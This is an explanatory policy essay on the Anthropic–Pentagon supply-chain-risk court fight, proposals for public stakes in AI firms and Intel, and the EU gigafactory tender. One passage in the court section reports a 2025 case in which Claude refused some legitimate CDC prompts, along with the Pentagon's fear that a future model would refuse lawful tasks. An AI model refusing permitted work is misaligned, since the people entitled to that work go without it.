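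More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the punishment. The company estimated that if the measures stayed in force, it could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and multiple billions of dollars of its 2026 revenue overall. The overall loss would be at least ten times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement.

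### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and challenges to the two designations went to different courts, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. A federal district court in San Francisco heard the challenge to the designation under Section 3252, a defense procurement law, along with the challenges to Trump's and Hegseth's orders. The challenge to the designation under Section 4713, a broader 2018 procurement law, went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

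| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Latest ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2 to 1, September 25, 2026 |

The Pentagon had never before publicly designated a company under Section 3252, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked that designation and the two orders on March 26. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference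 in how the military buys AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They acknowledged that Anthropic couldn't recover its losses from the government even if it won.

In her full ruling in August, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The Pentagon argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this argument because the restrictions had been in place for two years without any security complaint, and the record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. She also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting.

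Lin held that Congress wrote the statute out of concern about covert sabotage, and that a vendor doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon hadn't shown that it considered milder measures, such as excluding Claude under ordinary procurement rules. Its lawyers conceded that no law authorized Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic. They also backed away from the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. Their remaining concern was that the company might secretly tamper with a future version before delivering it.

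Lin accepted some of Anthropic's arguments but rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also left the Pentagon free to end its contracts lawfully and choose another supplier.

A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation. Section 4713 covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority held this doesn't require a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude not to do certain things, so in the majority's view the company manipulates how the product works. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would train a future Claude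 to refuse tasks the military considered necessary and the contract allowed.

That fear had some factual basis. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody found bad intent, but the incident shows that training can interfere with legitimate government work. However, the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it and can refuse to install one that fails, so the danger is mostly limited to restrictions that the tests miss.

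The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the May hearing (Law&Crime, *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*). In her dissent, she wrote that the law doesn't treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried about.

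The two rulings are partly compatible because the statutes are worded differently, and the D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. But the judges disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that it was punishing Anthropic's speech, while the majority thought it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of its terms, a finding reflected in the title of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Lin's account better explains the timing and the public insults. The majority's account fits Anthropic's history, since the company had long criticized military AI without punishment and lost its position only after refusing the new clause. Both motives were probably present, so the result depends largely on which side has to prove what would have happened without the speech.

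The majority's reading of "manipulate" is harder to accept because it seems to have no obvious limit. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could make a similar argument against any of them. Anthropic made a broader version of this point on October 13, when it asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor."

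The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work. The D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't bar other agencies from using Claude, and Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider bans.

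### The power to refuse and the power to punish

Anthropic kept its two prohibitions, and Hegseth didn't carry out his threat to compel it to supply Claude. It could refuse the government because it had a large commercial business. The government's lawyers pointed out that its valuation had risen during the dispute, although Lin attributed the limited damage to her March injunction. A small company that depended on defense contracts would have found it much harder to refuse, especially since winning in court wouldn't have recovered its losses.

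If many other vendors would accept its terms, as Hegseth said, the Pentagon could also have let Anthropic's agreement end and bought from them. Supporters of government purchasing could then have called the episode a success, since the buyer would have switched suppliers and the seller would have kept its principles. Lin distinguished the power to change suppliers, which any customer has, from the sovereign power to brand a company a security risk. Because only a government has the second power, disappointing it is much more dangerous for a company than disappointing another customer.

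Competition was also less complete than Hegseth suggested. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, and contractors had built it into their own products. In April, while the government was defending the ban in court, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model. Frontier models are harder to replace than ordinary office software because they differ in what they can do, and an agency that needs the best model for a particular task may have only one company to buy from.

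Other suppliers were also affected. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had lost contracts and might have to re-engineer products that included Claude. They also feared being treated the same way without any findings or a hearing. Companies that saw this happen will probably be more reluctant to ask for limits on how the government uses their models.

Purchasing therefore gives the government more control over its suppliers than it gives suppliers over the government. The Pentagon can require security measures, testing and access, and it can exclude a company that refuses. A supplier can maintain a usage limit that the Pentagon dislikes only as long as it is willing to risk losing the business, and the Pentagon can turn to other vendors. A lasting ban on AI mass surveillance would require an act of Congress, after which the "any lawful use" clause would no longer permit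 such surveillance.

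## The case for the public as shareholder

If defense contracts and federal land help an AI company grow rich, the government shares in that success only through taxes, because a customer has no claim on its supplier's profits. Supporters of public shareholding want the government to own part of the company too, though their reasons differ.

The Trump administration argues that taxpayers who finance a company should profit if it recovers. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the government's Intel shares were "like a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund," a state-owned pool of investments, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*.

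OpenAI argues that AI could enrich a few companies while many people lose work, so everyone should own some of the gains. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. He wants the public to have half of the stock and enough votes to stop decisions that would hurt people.

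The administration's argument applies well to Intel, which took billions of dollars in public money. It is weaker for OpenAI, whose investors are private, so a public stake in OpenAI would have to be justified by one of the other two arguments.

### The Intel deal, term by term

The Biden administration had awarded Intel grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, but by August 2025 Intel had received only part of the money. On August 22 the Commerce Department agreed to pay the rest in exchange for shares in the company.

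Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a disclosure to investors, shows that Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, for about $8.9 billion. About $5.7 billion of this came from the main CHIPS Act grant, and another $3.2 billion was due under Secure Enclave, a program for making military chips. The average price was $20.47 a share, below the market price.

The government received about two-thirds of the shares when the deal closed. A third party holds the rest in escrow until Intel receives the Secure Enclave money. If some of that money never arrives, the government gets half of the corresponding shares without paying for them, and Intel cancels the other half. At $20 a share, a $1 billion shortfall would leave 50 million shares in escrow, and the government would get 25 million of them.

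The government also got warrants for another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which manufactures chips, falls below 51 percent, and they expire after five years. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* put the value of the government's holding in late October 2026 at roughly $41 billion, which implies a share price of about $95. At that price, the government could pay $4.8 billion for shares worth almost $23 billion. Other shareholders would bear the cost, since their shares would represent a smaller part of the company. The warrants therefore penalize selling the foundry, but Intel could still sell it if a buyer offered enough to offset the penalty.

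The government has no seat on Intel's board and no right to internal company information, according to Roytburg. At shareholder meetings, it must support the board's nominees and proposals and oppose anything the board doesn't recommend. It may vote freely on a breach of the agreement, or on a proposal that would seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government or stop Intel from carrying out the deal. It also doesn't have to cast a vote that would break the law.

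These exceptions protect the deal but don't give officials a say over where Intel builds factories or which customers it serves. If anything, the stake strengthens Intel's management, because the board can count on a large block of votes. Intel warned investors that this would reduce other shareholders' influence.

### What the government gained and gave up

On paper, the government has made about $32 billion on its $8.9 billion investment in Intel, counting the shares still in escrow. The real gain may be larger, because the government had already awarded Intel that money as grants and might have paid it anyway without getting any shares.

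Lincicome (2026), in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, calls such gains an illusion. He argues that the government profits only if it sells, and that selling would scare off private investors. He also points out that Intel's stock fell almost 40 percent between June and August 2026. "Illusion" is too strong, since the government has sold corporate holdings at a profit before, including its warrants in the carmaker Chrysler in 1983. The Intel agreement has also allowed it to sell since late August 2026, through offerings to many investors at once. Lincicome's point that Intel accounts for nearly all of the portfolio's gains is better, because one very successful stock is poor evidence that officials are good at choosing companies.

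The government got its shares partly by giving up conditions on the grant. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 27 lists the changes. The department dropped the project milestones Intel had to meet before receiving money, the workforce requirements that went beyond the law, and its own right to a share of the cash from unusually profitable projects. It kept the ban on spending the money on dividends or share buybacks, and the limits on expansion and joint research abroad.

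The government already had an arrangement to share in Intel's success, which depended on the company building factories. The government's shares in Intel, however, can rise in value whether or not the company finishes another American plant. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* concludes that the share deal probably complied with the letter of the CHIPS Act but not its spirit.

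The administration's best defense is that the conditions may have been worth little by then. Intel had repeatedly delayed its Ohio plant and was planning layoffs, so it might have missed the milestones anyway. Withholding the money would have hurt the only US-based company that can make advanced chips. Taking shares was better than waiving the conditions and getting nothing in return.

Some critics on the left complain that the government took too little control. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* describes the result as "capital without control, ownership without governance."

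### Five percent of OpenAI

OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, proposed a public wealth fund. The fund would invest in frontier developers and other companies that use AI, and could pay its returns to American households (Deutscher, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, 2026). Sam Altman called the paper a starting point rather than a prescription (The Next Web, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund*, 2026).

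By June, CNBC was reporting that White House officials had discussed a government stake in OpenAI with Altman for more than a year, and that OpenAI would donate the shares. Trump told reporters that under such plans "the American public essentially becomes a partner." According to Moon (2026), the Financial Times reported in July that Altman had suggested that each leading AI company contribute a 5 percent stake.

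Trump later told TIME that he "might" take government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. He rejected nationalizing the leading AI companies in the same interview, TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* reports. In July, a source had told Reuters that Anthropic had held no talks with the administration about government ownership.

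At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a gift of 5 percent of the company would be worth $42.6 billion. At the $1.4 trillion valuation it was seeking by the fall, the stake would be worth $70 billion, or only about $200 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. A fund that paid out 5 percent of its value each year would send each of them about $10.

A 5 percent stake would also give the government almost no control. An ordinary shareholder proposal passes with more than half of the votes, so the government's 5 percent would matter only if the other shareholders were almost evenly divided. Even to block a proposal that needed two-thirds, the government would need more than a third of the votes.

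Shareholders also don't vote on most of the decisions that worry people about AI. They elect directors and approve mergers, while the board and managers decide whether to train or release a model. A government that wanted a say in those decisions would need special rights, which don't require a large stake. For example, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors through a special class of shares with a very small financial claim, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Golden shares similarly give their holder special rights without a large stake.

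### Half of every large AI company

Sanders introduced his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18, 2026. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, paid in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Companies with other businesses would first have to separate them from AI. SpaceX, for example, would presumably have to separate the AI developer xAI, which it owns, from its rocket business.

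A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. In his earlier op-ed, Sanders also proposed giving the government equal representation on each company's board.

Half of the votes would be enough to block any proposal that needs a majority, but not to pass one. Equal board representation could produce the same deadlock among directors. That may suit Sanders, who wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no." But a deadlocked board might also be unable to stop something already under way, such as a training run that managers had started under existing authority.

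The bill would yield far more money than OpenAI's proposal. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that a 5 percent annual payout could give every American more than $1,000. If half of these companies is worth $7 trillion, a 5 percent stake would be worth $700 billion, and the same payout rate would give each person about $100.

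The source of the cash is less clear. The fund couldn't sell its stock, and Sanders said the payments would come from company dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI firms aren't profitable. Private shareholders would normally receive the same dividend per share as the fund, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year to give the fund its $350 billion. That equals the high end of the combined 2026 capital spending forecasts from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Dividends that large would compete with the buildout for cash, while smaller ones would reduce the checks, at least until the companies earned much more.

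Sanders' office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have spent nothing to buy the stock, and the bill bans using the fund to bail out AI companies. But the public would share any loss in value because it would own half of the shares, and households that had come to rely on the payments would feel the loss.

The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, according to Fortune (2026). Democrats won control of Congress in November, but Trump could still veto it. His administration was divided over a much milder plan. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly supported a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put AI equity into Trump Accounts, the administration's investment accounts for children.

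### Anthropic's company-owned fund

On October 18, 2026, Anthropic proposed a version that would leave the government out. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the company plans to commit 5 percent of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approve. The money could go to nonprofits, to workers affected by AI or directly to particular groups of people. Anthropic said the fund's shares would not pay for lobbying or political donations.

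This would dedicate roughly 20 percent of Anthropic's shares to public purposes when combined with the founders' pledge to donate 80 percent of their wealth and a program that matches employees' donations. The board could add another 2 percent of its shares for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline Anthropic has not yet disclosed.

The formula allows a wide range of outcomes. Suppose Anthropic's value rises to ten times the baseline. If each step means a 50 percent rise over the previous step, the company would pass five steps, and the board could add 10 percentage points. If each step equals half of the original baseline, the company would pass 18 steps, and the board could add 36 points. The board could also add nothing, since the extra shares are discretionary.

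The fund would be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reports that Anthropic chose this form over a conventional nonprofit because it allows more kinds of giving. It also keeps the wealth inside the company until the fund gives it away. Anthropic has not said who will govern the fund, but as the owner it would ordinarily choose the managers.

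If the government held the same shares, elected officials could decide how to spend the proceeds, and voters could replace those officials. The government could also vote against Anthropic's management, unless it gave up that right as it did at Intel. Anthropic's fund would probably add no independent vote at shareholder meetings, because a company generally can't vote its own shares through a subsidiary it controls. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, recommended giving the shares directly to the public instead.

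Anthropic's proposal has an advantage for people who distrust state ownership, since officials would gain no financial interest in the company they regulate. It could also begin without an act of Congress. But the public would be relying on Anthropic's promise, much as it does with any corporate donor.

### A share of chip sales

The government can also take part of a company's revenue without owning any shares. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for export licenses. On $1 billion of sales, the government would receive $150 million, even if the companies made no profit. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* compares the arrangement to an equity stake because both can make money for the government.

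The legal doubts are serious. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports from any state, and the 2018 export control law forbids charging a fee for a license application. The administration can argue that the companies agreed to pay, so the money is neither a tax nor a fee. But a payment that a company must make to get permission to export looks a lot like both. The companies have little reason to challenge the payments in court while they want the licenses.

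The policy problem is just as serious. The government restricts these chips because they might help China's military, but if it takes a percentage of sales, it earns more by allowing more sales.

### How many stakes there are

The government publishes no complete list of its holdings, so outsiders count them. CSIS counted $10 billion in February 2026, most of it for Intel. The Cato Institute's tally was 12 companies that month (Lincicome 2026, *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism*) and 41 late in the year. The later figure includes warrants and the US Steel golden share. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio* tracks announced deals for "equity and quasi-equity stakes."

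| Source | Date in 2026 | Total | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | February | About $10 billion | Federal money committed in exchange for equity |
| Council on Foreign Relations | July | 30 deals, $26.7 billion | Announced equity and quasi-equity deals |
| Council on Foreign Relations, cited by Mint | Late October | 43 deals, about $30 billion | Announced deals for stock or warrants |
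| Cato Institute, cited by CBS News | Late in the year | 41 companies | Companies with federal stakes, including warrants and a golden share |

The rise from $10 billion to $30 billion partly reflects new deals, but the groups also count different things. Roytburg found that nine announced quantum-computing deals in the July total were closer to preliminary terms than signed agreements.

Federal budget rules treat a share purchase as spending and provide little means of recognizing later gains, so no budget document shows the rise in the Intel stake's value. Private companies in the portfolio may have no public securities filings.

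### When the regulator owns shares

If Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute is right that a shareholder can't regulate neutrally, the government might favor companies it holds shares in when it awards contracts or writes rules, and investors might avoid those companies' rivals. The government may already have favored Intel. Lincicome cites reports that Trump and Lutnick pressed Apple's chief executive to use Intel's factories when he came to the White House to ask for a tariff exemption, which Apple later received.

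For an AI company, the conflict could affect safety. Suppose the government owned $70 billion of OpenAI stock and was considering a rule that would delay a new model and cut the company's value by 10 percent. The rule would cost the public fund $7 billion. Officials might still adopt it, but they would have a financial reason to hesitate. Sanders' plan would make this conflict much larger, since blocking a profitable but dangerous model could shrink every American's annual check.

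Supporters of public shareholding can reply that the government already has a financial interest in these companies, since it taxes their profits and their employees' wages, yet still regulates them. A fund could hold the same percentage of every leading company, as Altman reportedly suggested, so that officials had no reason to favor one. Congress could also separate the people who manage the shares from those who write the rules.

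Equal stakes would deal with favoritism among the companies in the fund, but officials would still have a reason to go easy on the whole industry, and perhaps to protect it from newcomers. The tax comparison is also imperfect, because taxes come from every profitable company, whereas a fund would depend on a few AI developers. Separate management probably offers the most protection, though the Intel deal doesn't provide it, because the Commerce Department both holds the shares and administers export controls on chips.

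### What Congress has authorized

The Development Finance Corporation, which supports investment abroad, is the one agency Congress has clearly authorized to buy shares. A 2018 law lets it take minority stakes in companies. For most other deals, the administration relies on broad wording in laws that don't mention equity.

The CHIPS Act neither permits nor forbids the government to take shares in return for a grant. In 2022 Sanders and Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed requiring grant recipients to give the government equity or warrants, but the Senate never adopted their amendment. The administration can argue that the law's flexible contracting powers cover the Intel deal, but opponents can cite recent Supreme Court decisions that require Congress to clearly authorize agency decisions of great economic importance.

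A 1945 law also limits agencies' ability to acquire corporations to act on the government's behalf. It is unlikely to prevent a passive 9.9 percent stake, but a controlling stake would be more vulnerable to legal challenge. Intel warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration could find all or part of its deal unauthorized.

Lawfare points out that few parties are likely to sue. A company that agreed to give up shares will rarely challenge its own deal. A shareholder whose stake shrank, a competitor, or a company that lost a grant because it refused such a deal might sue, but each would face procedural obstacles.

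OpenAI's offer faces a further problem because, in June 2026, no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans equity in AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). Even if the government could accept donated shares, Congress would have to appropriate the money before the Treasury could pay the proceeds to households. A separate fund would need rules about who controls it. Sanders' bill provides them, but its compulsory transfer would probably lead to a court fight over whether it was a tax or a taking of property that requires compensation.

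During the 2008 financial crisis, Congress authorized the bank rescue before the government acquired its stakes, and created a special inspector general and an oversight panel. The current portfolio has no comparable system. Lincicome reported in August 2026 that a pending defense bill would explicitly let the Pentagon take ownership stakes, with some limits. He instead wants Congress to set terms for selling the holdings. Either law would settle questions that officials now answer one deal at a time.

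## The case for co-financed computing: EU gigafactories and UK AI Growth Zones

Public shareholding suits a country that has AI companies to own, and most of the leading ones are American. Supporters of co-financed computing are mainly concerned with other countries. They argue that in a country without large cloud companies, private investors won't build enough computing capacity unless the state puts in money, promises to be a customer or makes building cheaper.

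The argument is partly legal. A European hospital can rent computing from an American company, often in a data center in Europe, but American courts can order that company to hand over data it stores abroad. A site under European ownership and law would reduce that risk, though the US government would still decide which chips American companies may export. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also makes an economic argument in a proposal to the Council of the EU. It wants companies to be able to develop the next generation of models in Europe, on machines that researchers, startups and public bodies can also use.

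The EU promises to buy computing time from privately built centers, while the UK mainly tries to make such centers quicker and cheaper to build.

### From grants to guaranteed purchases

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the AI gigafactories in February 2025. The plan then was a €20 billion fund for up to five sites, according to Orru in *EU startet Ausschreibung für KI-Gigafabriken Anfang 2026*. When the Commission called for expressions of interest, it expected four or five proposals and received 77, covering 60 locations, as Commissioner Henna Virkkunen recalled in ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). An expression of interest required very little from a company, so the number was a poor guide to how many would eventually bid.

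The planned public funding then shifted from grants to guaranteed purchases. A 2025 draft from EuroHPC JU, the joint body through which the EU and participating countries fund supercomputers, proposed grants of up to 35 percent of the cost of the computing equipment. A January 2026 regulation allowed either grants or guaranteed purchases, and EuroHPC JU initially planned to let each bidder choose. The tender it published on July 30, 2026, offers only purchases.

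A grant arrives up front, when the consortium is paying for chips, whereas a purchase contract pays out only after the site opens. With a purchase contract, the consortium therefore has to borrow more or find more investors, but taxpayers don't pay for a center that never opens.

The Commission now hopes for up to seven sites, funded by up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. The EU would provide half of the public money and national governments the other half. Eighteen countries have signed the purchasing agreement, including France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*.

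### What the tender offers

EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divides the sites into two lots by size and the work into two phases.

| | Lot 1, medium sites | Lot 2, large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum size in phase one | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum size in phase two | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
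| Expected minimum power in phase two | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| EU money per site, phase one | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money per site, phase two | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| National money | At least equal to the EU's | At least equal to the EU's |

The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, is used here only as a unit of measurement. EuroHPC JU scores other chips by computing speed and memory bandwidth, and a chip with three times the H100's score counts as three H100s. A large site could therefore reach its final minimum with about 33,000 such chips. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) overstates the requirement when it reports that each site would house at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips.

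At their minimum sizes, all seven sites together would have 930 megawatts of computing capacity, compared with about 1,037 at the Anthropic-Amazon campus in Indiana. The two figures don't measure power in exactly the same way, and consortia may build more than the minimum. Still, a single gigafactory would be small for training a model meant to compete with the largest American ones. It would be more than enough for most university research and for adapting and running existing models.

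Most of the advertised €10 billion is also uncertain, and only about €2 billion is firm. The EU has committed €1 billion for phase one, which national governments must at least match. The other €4 billion of EU money depends on the 2028–2034 budget, which the member states and the European Parliament haven't agreed.

Bidders bear more of this uncertainty than the EU does. Each bidder must submit a binding plan to reach full size, while EuroHPC JU describes its phase-two contribution as an estimate. A consortium doesn't have to start the expansion until the money is available, but it then has only 12 months to finish. In practice it would need to secure land and a large power connection years earlier, without knowing whether the EU will fund the expansion.

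### One large site, worked through

Suppose a consortium wins a contract for a large site and spends €2 billion on the first phase. Of this, €1.5 billion goes on computing equipment, which under the tender includes chips, networking, racks, cooling and basic software. The other €500 million pays for the building and site.

The EU contributes 17 percent of the equipment cost, up to €200 million. Here 17 percent would be €255 million, so the EU contributes €200 million. One or more national governments add €200 million. The public bodies pay this €400 million in installments over five years, starting when the site opens, or €80 million a year.

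The consortium has to raise the whole €2 billion first. It also pays for electricity, staff and repairs. Because it buys the machines and the public buys only time on them, the consortium would ordinarily still own them after the public contracts end.

The consortium needs €300 million a year to recover the cost of the equipment over five years. Public purchases supply €80 million of that. Private customers have to supply the other €220 million, plus enough to cover running costs, interest and the building, so the public guarantee reduces the project's risk but does not remove it.

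If the EU funds phase two and the consortium buys another €2.5 billion of equipment, the EU would contribute 17 percent, or €425 million, and the national governments would match it. Total public purchases would then reach €1.25 billion, or about 31 percent of the equipment cost. The Commission's figure of 34 percent, twice the EU's 17, also applies only to equipment, so the public share of the whole project is smaller.

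This consortium would also fall well short of the advertised €1 billion in EU money. To get the full amount, a site would need about €5.9 billion of computing equipment. EuroHPC JU estimates that developing and running a gigafactory will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. At the upper figure, even a site that spent everything on equipment would qualify for only €850 million.

### What the public gets

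The public receives computing time, and the amount depends on the price in the winning bid. At a hypothetical €2 per H100-equivalent hour, €80 million would buy 40 million hours a year. That is equivalent to running about 4,600 of the site's 40,000 units, or 11 percent, around the clock. At €4 an hour the public would get half as much, so EuroHPC JU is right to make price part of the evaluation.

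At a large site, 60 percent of the computing time in the first contract is for platforms where researchers and developers train and run their own models, with direct access to the machines if they want it. The other 40 percent is for ready-made services, such as a translation model that a public office could use without hiring AI engineers.

A scientist who wants to train a very large model may need thousands of chips at once, and a steady 11 percent share is badly suited to that. The consortium must make its best efforts to provide one large block when public bodies ask, but it doesn't have to cancel a commercial customer's work.

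Bidders must quote prices for the life of the contract, which can run for six and a half years including construction. This protects the public if computing becomes scarce. But the cost of a given amount of computing usually falls as new chips arrive, so a good price in 2027 may look high by 2032. In phase two, the price per unit of performance can't exceed the original price, but it doesn't have to fall.

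### Control without ownership

Unlike the US government, which took a stake in Intel, the EU would own no part of a gigafactory, but it could veto important decisions about it. A Public Governance Body must approve any substantial change in the site's legal, financial or ownership structure, and any significant change in its strategic purpose. It must also approve access for foreign customers who might threaten the EU's security or autonomy.

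The consortium's lead member, called the coordinator, must be under European control. EuroHPC JU counts golden shares, vetoes, board appointments and financial dependence as forms of control, which makes it hard for a foreign company to run the site through a European front. If a company from an ineligible country later buys one of the contractors, the EU may have to end the contract.

Other consortium members can come from a long list of countries that includes the United States and the United Arab Emirates but not China. Orru reports that OpenAI said in 2025 it had expressed interest in joining. Under these rules, it could take part but not as the coordinator.

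The consortium must also keep operational data in the EU and have qualified staff from the coordinator or host run the critical systems from within the EU. Within four years of opening, the site should be using European-controlled cloud and AI software. These conditions mostly concern who owns the center, who uses it and where the data goes. They give the governance body no obvious power to stop a training run if a model looks dangerous. The EU handles that risk mainly through its AI Act.

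### The American customers

As an exception to the strictest conditions, a large commercial tenant, which could be an American cloud company, may run its own part of the site without meeting all the sovereignty rules. The governance rules on screening users still apply to the whole site.

Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains why the exception may be hard to avoid. A gigafactory needs large customers that can sign long contracts, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google will account for about 65 percent of European data center demand by 2028, according to a Commission assessment. In the worked example, the consortium needs at least €220 million a year from private customers. Few European AI companies could commit to much of that, but a large American company could commit to all of it.

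The EU gigafactories will probably be European-owned but use American chips and rent space to American companies. The Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help consortia get hardware, and Virkkunen has acknowledged that Europe can't yet make such chips itself. The tender makes European-designed chips optional.

KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI industry association, asked EuroHPC JU in a March letter for a stricter rule that would exclude any consortium in which a non-European cloud giant had a dominant position. The tender partly meets this request by requiring a European coordinator. But a customer that rents most of a gigafactory's capacity can have a lot of influence over its operator without owning a stake. To address this, EuroHPC JU requires a plan for widening the customer base over time, which will be hard to enforce if the smaller European customers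 don't come.

I think that is the right place to look for weakness in the scheme, but banning the American tenants would probably make it worse, because a half-empty center would do little for European AI even under full European control.

### Seventy-seven proposals and the wait for bids

The Commission originally hoped to choose the winners by the end of 2025. It planned to open the tender that December, then in early 2026. It opened the tender on July 30, 2026, with bids due on November 12.

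On October 22, three weeks before the original deadline, EuroHPC JU had received no bids for the gigafactories, according to Europa Press sources cited in Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). It moved the deadline to December 3. The absence of early bids is only weak evidence of low interest, because companies often submit large tenders in the final days. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, still predicted that day that Spain would host one of the first sites, although the Spanish consortium hadn't applied yet.

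On November 5, EuroHPC JU set separate deadlines for the two lots, giving bidders for medium sites until February 4, 2027, so that governments could finish their budget procedures and commit money, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). For technical reasons, it also discarded every draft and submitted bid in its system and asked companies to enter them again. It later moved the deadline for large sites to December 30 to give bidders more time, El Derecho reports.

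Virkkunen called the November delay "very regrettable" but said national governments had asked for it. Their problem is that the EU can't pay for a site unless at least one government matches the money, and a government has to commit hundreds of millions of euros without any role in choosing the winner. EuroHPC JU keeps governments out of the selection partly so that the support doesn't count as state aid, which EU law restricts.

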